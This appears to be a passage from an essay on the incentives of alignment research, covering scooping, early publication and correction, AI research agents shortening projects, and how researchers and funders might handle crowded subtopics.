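Errors are much harder to correct when a claim depends on a closed or expensive model. The main experiments by Tan's group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so outsiders can repeat them only while the company offers that model, though the group also repeated its work on open Qwen models, which don't have this limitation. If a company reports that a method worked while training its most advanced system, nobody outside can rerun the training. According to Transformer, training such a system in 2025 took more than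 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. In crystallography, by contrast, a second team can afford to repeat the work with another crystal.

Early publication is more worthwhile when errors are easy to correct. If an alignment paper comes out a month early and a correction follows three months later, readers gain as long as the hurried version is worth at least 67 percent as much as the corrected one. The threshold in the earlier calculation for protein structures was 84 percent.

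This assumes readers notice the correction, and some may already have built on the first version. More than 40 later posts and comments link to the inoculation announcement. If a popular result is wrong, repeating the experiment may take little work compared with redoing everything that depends on it.

### Research agents

AI research agents can make projects much shorter. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes an example from quantum cryptography in 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at a research institute in Berkeley. Ragavan, working alone, and Sahai, working with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara, both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which found the main ideas for their proofs. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, about two weeks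 after the idea had formed.

Neither team knew about the other until a mutual friend saw the overlap on the day they submitted. When a project lasts two weeks, news of it has little time to spread, so rivals may not know about each other even in a sociable field. Agents also make it easier to enter a race. Ananth said that when someone now mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it."

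Shorter projects are not necessarily worse. The table shows what happens in the worked example of Hill and Stein's model if agents make all the work ten times faster. In every row but the last, second place earns 80 percent as much credit as first.

| | Months worked | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, even chance of a rival, start times up to six months apart | 21 | 0.83 |
| Ten times faster, otherwise the same | 4.7 | 0.98 |
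| Ten times faster, certain rival, start times up to five weeks apart | 2.7 | 0.89 |
| The same, but second place earns nothing | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Faster work improves quality here because a team can finish most of a project before the risk of being scooped grows much. Even when a team is certain to have a rival who starts within five weeks, quality is higher than it was without agents. Quality falls sharply only if the runner-up gets no credit. The quality of alignment research may therefore depend more on how the field divides credit than on how fast its agents are.

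The calculation assumes that agents speed up every part of a project equally. Suppose instead that a project takes ten weeks of experiments and two weeks of careful human checking. Skipping the checking would save 17 percent of the time. If agents cut the experiments to one week, skipping the checking would save 67 percent, so a hurried team would have much more reason to skip the checking, which agents can't yet do.

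Human checking still mattered in the cryptography case. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and others had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, so the new paper's contribution was the proof that the scheme offered stronger security.

Two teams that use the same model may also make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, each team had a 70 percent chance of being right, and agreement raised that chance to 98 percent because wrong teams rarely gave the same answer. If a shared model leads wrong teams to the same answer nine times in ten, agreement raises it only to 86 percent.

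Agents could also make checking easier. If a company publishes its code and data, an agent might rerun the experiment on several models in a few days. But an exact rerun repeats any flaw in the experiment's design. An agent that reran the original inoculation experiments would have found the same effect, but the hard part was deciding what else could explain it. Alignment experiments are harder to check than proofs, which a mathematician can check step by step, because researchers often disagree about what an experiment shows even when it ran correctly.

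Researchers might also use the time that agents save to write longer papers. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) presents an economic model of young academics who compete for a fixed number of places in prestigious journals. In the model, when AI makes good papers easier to write, journals raise their standards and everyone works as hard as before to keep up. This is wasteful for the researchers, but some of the extra work would go into checks. Such extra work is less likely on a forum where anyone can post, because no editor demands it.

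### Choices for researchers and funders

There is a good case for entering a crowded subtopic, because crowds often gather around important questions and an early team can bring the first result forward considerably. Working in parallel is especially valuable if the answer is useful only for a short time. Suppose companies need an answer within six months, and a project that takes six months has a 40 percent chance of finding it. Three teams working at the same time, with independent chances, would raise that to 78 percent. Three attempts in a row would be just as likely to succeed but would take up to 18 months.

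A team that comes second can still contribute a lot. Wichers's group showed that inoculation preserved useful skills in several settings that Tan's group had not studied. Whether it makes sense to enter a crowded subtopic depends mostly on the penalty for coming second. If the penalty is small, a researcher can enter, take the time to work carefully and accept the risk of being second. If it is large, a funder could reduce it by promising to judge a scooped project on its quality. Entering is least useful when a newcomer uses the same model, data and method as everyone else, because the new result is a poor check on the others.

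Checking the first result carefully is the best choice when repair is cheap, as it is for many experiments on small open models. Suppose 20 teams each plan to spend a month building on a paper that has a 30 percent chance of being seriously wrong. If a one-month check would catch the error two times out of three, it saves the teams an average of four months of wasted work in total. The checker gets only a small part of that benefit, so funders have good reason to pay for the check. They should pay for new controls as well as exact repeats. For results on closed models, funding may be less useful than access, which only the company can give.

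Coordination depends on whether rivals can find each other. Hill and Stein describe a custom among early crystallographers in which a team that had grown a crystal could announce it, and others would usually leave that team to solve the structure. This worked because growing the crystal was the uncertain part, so a second team added little after that. The custom broke down when the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

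The custom of leaving a problem to the team that announced it would be hard to revive in alignment research. The field is growing fast, and a two-week project may be over before others have read the announcement. The result of an alignment experiment can also stay uncertain until the end, so keeping other teams away would often deprive the field of a useful check. The inoculation groups kept their experiments separate but shared a name and a release, which suits the field better. If they had found each other earlier, they could also have planned their experiments to cover different explanations.

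Funders and companies can encourage such arrangements. In a policy brief, Hill and Stein argue that government subsidies for collaborative research can weaken the incentive to cut corners. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading AI companies coordinate and collaborate on safety research. Company results are the hardest for outsiders to see and repeat, so coordination would probably help most there. But a single joint project would leave nobody independent to check it, so companies could have a second group repeat the most important experiments.

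Leaving a crowded topic makes most sense when researchers agree on its importance for poor reasons. If many of them chose it because the same few funders and laboratories favoured it, their number is weak evidence that it deserves so many people. Nanda's team left a crowded goal but stayed in its field. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it can test whether its methods help.

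A researcher who leaves a crowded subtopic gives up the chance to build on other people's tools and may find that the neglected topic is neglected for a good reason. Funders can take this risk more easily than individuals. Like Kitcher's laboratory head, they can also move several people to a new topic together, so none of them has to leave first.
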